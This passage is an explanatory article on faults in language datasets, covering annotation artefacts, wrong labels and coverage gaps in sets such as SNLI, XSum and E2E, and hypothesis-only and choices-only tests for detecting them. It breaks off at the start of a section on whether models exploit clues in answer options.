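# Documenting and refining language datasets: annotation artefacts, coverage gaps, wrong labels, and why they go unrecorded

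## What a language dataset contains and how it can be faulty

A language dataset is a collection of texts, usually paired with answers, that researchers use to teach a computer system a language task or to measure how well it does the task. The task may be sorting sentences into categories, answering questions, summarising news articles or turning database records into prose. Research groups share these datasets, and a popular one can stay in use for more than ten years. Researchers keep finding faults in them. Some faults arise because the people who wrote the answers took shortcuts, as people do in repetitive work. Others come from programs that gather text from the web without checking it. Whoever finds a fault can change the data, which is called refinement, or write down what they have learned about it, which is called documentation.

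### The parts of a dataset

A dataset consists of items, each of which pairs an input with the answer that the dataset treats as correct. This answer is called a gold label if it is a category, or a reference if it is a text, such as a summary. Annotators supply or check the answers, following instructions called guidelines. Dataset builders normally divide the items into a training split, from which a system learns; a development split, on which the system's makers compare settings; and a test split, which they hold back for the final score.

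Natural language inference is a task with gold labels in which a system reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, recruited about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give an example from the dataset in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis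 is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis says the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Labels like these depend on the guidelines. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The label is contradiction if both sentences are about the same sinking and neutral otherwise. Using photo captions settles most such cases, because both sentences describe one scene.

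The labels also depend on how many people judged each pair. Four more annotators labelled about 57,000 of SNLI's 570,000 pairs, and the gold label for those pairs is the one that at least three of the five people, including the pair's writer, chose. The majority disagreed with the writer on 6.8% of these pairs, and 2.0% had no majority. Every development and test item was checked this way, but more than nine in ten training items were not and carry only the label their writer intended.

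XSum is a summarisation dataset built without annotators. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC news articles and used the introductory sentence above each article as its reference summary. A program found each sentence by a tag in the page's code. In one item, the reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach, and the article beneath it names the beach and describes the scene. The journalist wrote that sentence to introduce the story, which is similar to summarising it but not the same task.

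In a data-to-text dataset, each input is a record. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) shows an example from E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions written by crowd workers. The input lists seven facts about a place: its name (Cotto), type (coffee shop), food (English), price (under £20), customer rating (low), location (riverside) and a nearby place (The Portland Arms). One worker included all seven in a sentence, but E2E has about eight references per input, and other workers described Cotto less carefully.

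### Four kinds of fault

The bamboo-sticks item contains an annotation artefact, a pattern left by the way people wrote or labelled the data that makes it possible to predict the label without the skill the task is meant to test. Workers could make a false caption by adding "not", and enough of them used negation that it became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The sample item shown to workers changed "dogs" to "animals" in the true caption and added "to catch a stick" to the possible one, and generic nouns and statements of purpose became signs of entailment and neutrality. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses, and so unable to compare the sentences, still predicted about two thirds of SNLI's test labels correctly.

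A wrong label or reference is a fault in an individual item. One worker's description of Cotto puts the coffee shop in the city centre and omits the price. A subtler case is an XSum reference that says Zac Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election. The year is right, but the article never gives it, so it counts as a hallucination under the definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). That definition covers any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true, but exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.

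Annotators can disagree about an example without its label being wrong. SNLI pairs the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with a hypothesis about a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and it would be an error only if it broke the dataset's own guidelines. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the labelling, and demonstrates the approach on inference data.

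A dataset has a coverage gap when a kind of language, topic, speaker or input that belongs to the task hardly occurs in the data. SNLI, for example, is built from photo captions, which describe visible scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) point out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that SNLI therefore has too few sentences about time, belief and obligation for them to affect a system's score. They built another dataset, MultiNLI, from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction.

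Data can also be sound for one purpose and poor for another. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, gathered articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet points printed beside them. They blanked out one name at a time in the bullet points to make about a million fill-in-the-blank questions. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, put the bullet points back in order and treated them as a summary of several sentences. The result, CNN/DailyMail, became one of the most popular summarisation datasets. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, cite a reference summary for an article on a luxury handbag that opens with a "rare tote" and names Hermès only in its last sentence. Its three lines work as bullet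 points beside an article but are hard to follow as a paragraph. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, conclude that the design worked well for reading comprehension but does not work for summarisation.

It matters to tell these faults apart because fixing one can leave another in place. All three bamboo-sticks hypotheses are labelled correctly. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts make no single example incorrect; the problem is how the examples are distributed. Relabelling all of SNLI perfectly would not remove any instance of "not" or add any sentences about belief or obligation.

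MultiNLI's labels were about as reliable as SNLI's, since individual annotators agreed with the gold labels 88.7% of the time, against 89.0% for SNLI. Yet the strongest model that Williams and colleagues tried, trained separately on each dataset, scored 86.7% on SNLI and only about 72% on MultiNLI. SNLI's scores had therefore overstated how well such models handled English, even though its labels were good enough. MultiNLI still contained artefacts, because Williams and colleagues kept SNLI's way of collecting hypotheses, and the classifier that ignored the premise still beat chance comfortably on the new data.

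### Faults in training data and in test data

Faults in training data affect a system's output, while faults in test data affect only its score. To separate the two effects, Dušek and colleagues wrote a script that read each E2E reference and corrected the input record to match it. They then trained a text generator called TGen on the original and on the cleaned data, and tested both versions on both test splits. They calculated the error rate as the number of facts that the output added, omitted or got wrong, divided by the number of facts in the input. They also computed BLEU, a standard score for word overlap with the references.

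| Training data | Test data | Error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.27% | 66.41 |
| Cleaned | Original | 0.12% | 66.24 |
| Original | Cleaned | 4.05% | 39.23 |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 0.87% | 40.73 |

Training on cleaned data removed 97% of the errors on the original test split, but BLEU fell slightly. A researcher who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the cleaning achieved nothing. This is probably partly because the original references also omit facts, so a complete description matches them no better than an incomplete one. BLEU itself is also part of the problem, since it rose by only 1.5 points even on the cleaned test split. Cleaning did not help every system. A second generator, SC-LSTM, still had an error rate of 29% on the original test split after training on cleaned data.

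Faulty references can do the same damage when they serve only as worked examples in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked human raters whether summaries were faithful to their articles. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, a leading model at the time, scored 0.97 out of 1 on XSum with no examples and 0.77 after seeing five XSum references. When the same references were used to score summaries automatically, the scores were nearly useless as a guide to faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared the raters' ranking of systems by faithfulness with the ranking by ROUGE-L, another overlap score, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was −0.27 on XSum and 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail.

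A fault in both the training and test splits may not show in the score. Builders often assign items to splits at random, so if a system learns to associate "not" with contradiction, the same association in the test split raises its score.

Both effects appear in word sense disambiguation, a much older task in which a system decides which dictionary meaning a word has in its context. Standard systems had stayed at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes relabelling their training corpus with a frontier language model and retraining three of them with no other change. The three systems gained several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched, so wrong training labels had been lowering their accuracy. Wrong test labels largely determined the ranking of systems above 90%.

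Whether errors matter more in training data or evaluation data varies. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports that, in recognising handwriting in Arabic script, cleaning the evaluation data changed measured error rates more than training on cleaned data did. But training data usually get less checking, as in SNLI. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) makes the same point generally and adds that error rates in training sets may be higher than the published figures for test sets.

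### Changing the data and recording what people know about them

Refinement changes the data, and can involve correcting labels, rewriting references, removing items or collecting new ones. Documentation leaves the data unchanged and describes for later users how the builders collected them, what they are for and what is wrong with them, usually in a structured description called a dataset card, published with the dataset. Only refinement can stop a system from learning a fault or correct a distorted score, because a documented fault is still in the data.

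Refinement has limits that only a written record can make up for. Editing SNLI's photo captions cannot turn them into a sample of telephone conversation, but a dataset card can warn users that SNLI contains none. Researchers also disagree about what cleaning should remove. Maynez and colleagues hold that a summary may include outside knowledge if it is true and improves the summary, so they would accept the "2016" that a stricter editor would delete. Users of the edited version need to know which rule the editor followed. Cleaning is also seldom complete. When Dušek and colleagues checked 200 of their corrected E2E items by hand, 39 still had some mismatch.

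A corrected version of a dataset can also mislead people if it is released without explanation. The same TGen model, trained on the same original data, scored 66 BLEU on the old E2E test and 39 on the new one. The score fell because the new test split has more varied inputs and fewer references for each, and Dušek and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two figures.

Old copies of a dataset stay in use, and new datasets are built from them. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) turns XSum into a Hindi summarisation dataset, and unsupported content in the English references will carry over into the Hindi ones unless someone removes it. *Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of large models, includes tests built from both XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Other researchers fix the references only for their own experiment. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced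 the original references with summaries written by a language model, citing earlier ratings of 4.5 out of 5 for such summaries and 3.6 for the originals. That was a reasonable fix for the comparison, but anyone who downloads the original data still gets the original references.

Researchers often notice faults like these, but only one of the 66 text-generation papers that Gehrmann and colleagues surveyed added to a dataset's documentation. Why do people so seldom record what they find in the documentation, where the next user will look?

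## Testing sentence-pair datasets for annotation artefacts

An annotation artefact can arise from items that are all individually correct, so reading them one at a time seldom reveals it. The usual test is to remove part of every item and check whether a model can still predict the labels. In natural language inference, a model that never receives the premise should do no better than guessing.

### The partial-input test

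*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every item in the training and test splits down to that part, trains a new model on the shortened training items, and measures its accuracy on the shortened test items. The result is called a partial-input baseline, or a hypothesis-only baseline if only the hypothesis is kept. For multiple-choice questions, testers can keep only the answer options. Training is essential because nothing about the word "cat" suggests contradiction until a model has processed thousands of labelled hypotheses in which "cat" occurs mostly in those labelled as contradictions.

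The accuracy means little until the tester compares it with the majority-class rate, which is the score for giving every item the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, and predicted 67.0% of SNLI's labels correctly, against a majority-class rate of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres, against majority-class rates of just over 35%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

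In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a small neural network. The figures below are for test splits, except MultiNLI's, which are for its development split.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority-class rate | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
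| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from another dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | A program swapped words for supposed paraphrases | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from the premise | 85.3% | 85.3% |
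| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The baseline beat the majority-class rate on six of the ten datasets, by the widest margin on SNLI. The comparison matters because a high score may only reflect how common one label is. On ADD-1, the baseline scored 85%, the same as always giving the most common label.

A high baseline score needs a closer look because it can have several causes. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a model can label correctly by learning which nouns refer to people. Labelling them this way uses knowledge about the world but does not test inference from a premise. With that knowledge, the baseline beat the best published score (80.6%) for systems that had both sentences. In FN+, the clue was bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses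 that the model had correctly labelled as entailed and found 88% of them grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

To find the cause, testers list the words most strongly associated with each label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of how often a word and a label occur together to how often they would by chance. They added 100 to each count to keep rare words from topping the list. Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of each word's occurrences that had each label, kept the words with high shares and sorted them by frequency, because a common word affects more items.

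The last step splits the test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, and "hard" items, which it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three inference systems. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's same-genre test set it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this conclusion, but the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard items by definition, so a system that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise a good deal.

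### How the writing task produced the patterns

SNLI's workers had good reason to write quickly, and the easiest way to write a true sentence is to leave out some of the premise's details. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word already occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, and 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer. Neutral hypotheses, which may or may not be true, need an extra detail. They are therefore longer, with a median of nine words, and often contain an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" or a reason introduced by "because".

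Photo captions usually describe somebody doing something, so workers asked to write a false sentence could say that the person was asleep, which contradicts almost any such caption. Poliak and colleagues' list of ten common giveaway words for contradiction includes "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps", along with "Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction. "Cat" probably became a clue for contradiction because many of the photographs show dogs.

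The word lists fit the suspicion that the sample item in the instructions encouraged some of these habits. Its true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues did not repeat the task with a different sample, so the link is only inferred from the finished data. MPE provides some evidence that the writing task in general is to blame. Its text comes from the same collection of photo captions as SNLI's, but its hypotheses are simplified captions of the same photo or another one, so nobody had to invent a falsehood. On MPE, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. However, the model also had much less to learn from, because MPE has only 10,000 pairs and SNLI has 550,000.

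The classifier reached 67% on SNLI by combining many weak clues. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so removing a short list of words would not have repaired the dataset.

### A significance test for single words

Ranking words by PMI requires researchers to set an arbitrary minimum frequency, because a word that occurs only once always goes with a single label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical test that takes frequency into account. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. They reason that competent readers get meaning from the way words combine. "Amazing" in a film review may follow a "not" or be sarcastic, so a reader would not judge the review by that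 word alone.

In a competency problem with three labels, each label should accompany a given word one third of the time. The test measures how far the data depart from that:

z = (p̂(y|x) − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word x occurs, p̂(y|x) is the share of those occurrences with label y, and p0 is the expected share, which is 1/3 for inference data. The denominator is how much the share would typically vary by chance.

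Suppose a word occurs in 300 hypotheses, of which 180 are contradictions. The share is 0.6, which exceeds the expected share by 0.267. The denominator is √(0.222/300), or 0.027, so z is about 9.8. If the word occurs in 30 hypotheses and 18 are contradictions, the share is still 0.6, but z is only about 3.1.

A z of 3.1 would be convincing for one word chosen in advance, but a tester who checks 10,000 words against three labels makes 30,000 comparisons, and some will produce a z above 3 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, which here raises the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level from 1.96 to about 4.8. The word with 300 occurrences is well above this threshold, and the word with 30 is below it.

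Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, with a stricter risk level of 1%. Far more words failed than had appeared on earlier lists. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label. They are too common and too mildly skewed for a PMI ranking to pick out, but they fit annotators' habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral.

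Gardner and colleagues also tested whether trained models respond to such words, by giving a model one word as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For RTE, an older inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are nothing like normal use. They also used different models for the two datasets.

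Larger datasets show more artefacts that are statistically significant, and a simple model of biased writing explains why. Imagine a task with two labels and a writer who draws on an unbiased stock of examples. When a certain word appears with the less expected label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws another. The writer therefore keeps every example of the word with the expected label but only a fraction 1 − r of the others, so the expected label's share becomes 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't change that share, but it reduces the chance variation, so z grows with the square root of n and even a slight bias eventually becomes detectable. The expected z for this word reaches 4.8 after about 8,300 occurrences. Gardner and colleagues saw this effect in SNLI, where a random sample of about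 a quarter of the data had far fewer significant words than the whole, although the same people had written it.

For this reason, the number of significant words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. Significance is also a poor measure of how much a word damages a dataset. With three labels, a word that occurs 30,000 times passes the 4.8 threshold if just 34.7% of its occurrences share a label. A tester should therefore report that percentage as well as z.

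### Whether a single word may legitimately predict the label

Other researchers have disputed the test's premise that no word should predict the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analysed a toy grammar and showed that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can show no correlation even though changing it would change the label. Almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so Eisenstein concludes that people must use their knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations threaten a model's reliability.

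*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that correlate with it but are also needed to determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation is one example. A model that learned to ignore "not" would avoid one artefact but get many inferences wrong.

Inference data give a further reason for doubt, because a vague sentence is true in more situations than a detailed one. "There are people outdoors" follows from many photo captions, so "people" would be associated with the entailment label even if every worker took great care. Gardner and colleagues make exceptions themselves. In data they tested on whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it, they do not count the pairing of "have" and "of" as an artefact, because "of" hardly ever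 attaches to "have" in modern English. Eisenstein recommends this kind of judgement.

Their premise is more convincing as a goal for people who build test sets than as a description of language. They accept that "amazing" is a useful clue if someone only wants to sort film reviews, but object to it in data meant to test understanding. In practice, the z-test gives a good shortlist of words, which someone then has to examine.

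### What partial-input scores leave open

A low score from a hypothesis-only or premise-only baseline does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI. Code A in the premise with code B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral, with similar rules for the other codes. No code word identifies a label by itself, so the codes do not help a baseline that sees only one of the sentences. A model that sees both can learn the nine combinations and get every label right while ignoring the rest of the text.

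They then found a milder case in the real data. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, scored 70.1% when they trained it on SNLI's hypotheses alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training items were about children smiling at cameras. The model had no information about what this boy was doing, although its prediction could be called knowledge of the world.

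A low score may also come from a weak test. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21–29% for two instruction-tuned models, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts. If the models were prompted with the hypotheses without first being trained on them, they could not learn which patterns in the hypotheses predict the labels. A score below chance fits this explanation, because a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing has an average F1 of only about 17% on balanced data, whatever artefacts the hypotheses contain.

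A high hypothesis-only score also doesn't show that the model people actually use, which is trained on both sentences, ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether such a model would follow the premise when the hypothesis alone suggested a different label. They picked items that simple models had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to change the right answer. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a lush green field. In the new premise she rides the ox through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

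They edited 300 SNLI items this way, 50 for each possible change of label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had scored 91% on the ordinary test set. It got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right for five of the six changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model had clearly learned to use the premise despite the dataset's many artefacts. But the "they don't" in the title goes too far, since accuracy was below 91% for every type of change and only 42% for one.

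In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea to test more models and datasets. They took items that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the label should become neutral. Models trained on RTE changed their predictions 97–100% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47–82% of the time, and in the remaining cases still predicted entailment or contradiction.

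The two studies are compatible, partly because they used different data. Elazar and colleagues could not include SNLI because its captions describe such similar scenes that a random premise often seems to be about the same person. "Neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. They also found that a high partial-input score is a poor predictor of how full models behave. In reading comprehension, models given only part of the input did very well, yet the full models nearly always responded when the input changed. To find out whether a model ignores the premise, a tester has to change the premise and see whether the model's answers change.

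### Comparing the remedies

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy items to remove artefacts can create new ones. Removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also discards useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead.

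Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the z-test to filter a new dataset as they built it in batches. Before each batch, they calculate z for every feature of the data accepted so far and list the most skewed features for each label. The features include words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. The filter accepts an item only if it has none of the features listed for its own label. If "nobody" is on the contradiction list, for example, the filter rejects contradictions containing the word but could accept a neutral item containing it. Because the lists are updated after every batch, the filter should also catch a word that starts to skew towards a different label.

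A filter can only remove items, so Wu and colleagues also generated new ones. They trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to write premises and hypotheses like SNLI's. The filter rejected about 85% of what it wrote, since the generator had learned the artefacts along with everything else. They then retrained it to avoid the skewed features, filtered its output and combined it with a filtered SNLI to make a dataset of 928,000 pairs. BERT scored as follows on SNLI's test set after training on each version:

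| Training data | All test items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new items | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new items | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Training on the fully filtered data raised scores on the hard items by 2.5 points and lowered overall scores by 2.4. Some of that loss is expected, because a model can still use the artefacts to score higher on the test set. The benefit was much larger on HANS, a test set in which word overlap between the sentences is misleading. BERT's score there rose from 54.4% to 67.7% after training on a filtered and extended MultiNLI. Stronger models gained less. RoBERTa-large rose from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS with one version of the new data, and ALBERT-xxlarge, another large model, did not improve on MultiNLI's same-genre hard items.

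People can also edit existing items by hand. Gardner and colleagues calculated that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits remove the bias in a word if they change the label about half the time. If every edit changes the label, a word that leaned towards one label may end up leaning towards the other. They found that in a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, where the label changed in 43% of edits for the typical word, editing brought nearly all the skewed words within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the edited data were as skewed as the originals.

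Other methods change how the model is trained. Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data. T5-large then changed its answer for 99.7% of swapped premises, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. This is a large improvement for little work, but it shows only that the model now recognises unrelated sentences. They point out that a model could pass their test by checking for shared words and would still fail on HANS.

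In product-of-experts training, a hypothesis-only model runs alongside the main model, so that the main model learns mostly from items whose labels are hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that this reduced a measure of agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, and calls the effect substantial. The reduction looks modest, although zero agreement would be the wrong target because the hypothesis-only model is often right.

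The easiest remedy is to leave the data alone and report the score on the hard items next to the overall score, as Gururangan and colleagues recommend. This doesn't fix the training data, and the hard subset is itself skewed because it consists of items whose clues point to the wrong label. Which items count as hard also depends on the classifier used to make the split. Feng and colleagues used BERT, which solves more items from the hypothesis alone than the fastText classifier Gururangan and colleagues used, so the two hard subsets differ. Anyone who reports a hard score should therefore name the classifier.

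### Inference data written by language models

Many dataset builders now use language models instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether this avoids artefacts. They gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, and had each model write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions. Ten words were enough to label more than 60% of the model-written hypotheses correctly, but barely beat the majority-class rate on SNLI.

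GPT-4's data had the strongest artefacts, mainly because GPT-4 repeated itself. When asked for false sentences, it wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and about a third of its contradictions contain the word "swimming". Checking the labels would not have revealed these artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% they agreed with in a sample of SNLI's.

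The models share some habits with the crowd workers, such as using generic words like "person" and "outdoors" for entailment, invented purposes for neutral sentences and negation for contradiction. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI's own. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the originals, so the models had not simply copied SNLI. Several giveaway words came from the sample item in the prompt, as seems to have happened with the human workers.

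These results come from one prompt and unfiltered output. Each request was also separate, so a model had no record of having used the swimming pool before, whereas the crowd workers were advised not to reuse sentences. A builder who looks for artefacts and revises the prompt can produce fewer of them. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for INLI, a dataset of 40,000 hypotheses written by Google's Gemini-Pro. INLI has four labels because it divides entailment into explicit and implied.

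At first the model generated each kind of hypothesis separately, and many did not fit their labels. Asking it to justify each one fixed that, but the neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others and nearly all the contradictions contained negation. Requesting all the hypotheses together made their length and structure more even, but words such as "inappropriate" still marked the implied entailments in part of the data. In the final version, the model started from the implied entailment and changed only the words needed to produce the other three, and most of the results were then paraphrased.

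A hypothesis-only model scored 59.5% on INLI, compared with 70.9% on SNLI and 64.2% on MultiNLI. Havaldar and colleagues say this is in line with other datasets and suggests few artefacts. But INLI has four equally common labels, so guessing would score only 25%. The INLI score is 34.5 points above that, while the SNLI and MultiNLI scores are 36.6 and 28.8 points above their majority-class rates. Labels were about as easy to predict from INLI's carefully prompted, model-written hypotheses as from those that crowd workers wrote for SNLI ten years earlier.

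## Testing multiple-choice datasets for clues in the answer options

A multiple-choice item has a question, a correct option and one or more wrong options, called distractors. Distractors may differ from correct answers in length, style or topic, much as SNLI's false hypotheses differed from its true ones. Testers look for such differences by giving a model the options without the question, a partial-input baseline called a choices-only test. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should score at chance, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

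### Prompting a model and fine-tuning it

Testers can run the test by prompting an existing model to pick an option, which it must do using only its general knowledge and familiarity with exams. They can instead fine-tune a model on many sets of options with the correct one marked, then test it on sets it has not seen. Fine-tuning also finds patterns specific to one dataset, including patterns that no person would notice.

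Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose answers from the options alone. Where a dataset had no training split, they trained on half of the test items and tested on the other half. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, the model scored 23% when only prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. The table gives its fine-tuned scores.

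| Dataset | What it asks | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The likeliest ending of a short description | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | The same (a cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | Questions about common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 10% | 41% |
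| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 fields | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

GoldenSwag was made to fix HellaSwag's faults. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher. A builder who tests only by prompting can therefore conclude that the clues are gone when a trained model can still find them. The fine-tuned model's score may have risen because GoldenSwag has fewer items with two acceptable endings. On such items, no classifier can reliably predict which ending the dataset treats as correct.

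The correct answer was often easy to pick out when a language model had written some or all of the options. The fine-tuned model beat chance by 14 points on MMLU and by 31 on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write both questions and options from a document.

Some of the clues are easy to see. In an MMLU-Pro question about which components of complex cells are missing from bacteria, the correct option lists six components, while most of the others list three. Another question is about the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The correct answer, "0", is the only option without the unit J/K, and the model given only the options chose it. Gemma 3, another open model, was given the whole question but calculated the change for the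 gas alone (2.88 J/K) and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

These scores show how well a trained model can separate correct options from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that a model given the whole item ignores the question. The same limit applies to hypothesis-only baselines.

### Whether models exploit clues or work out the question

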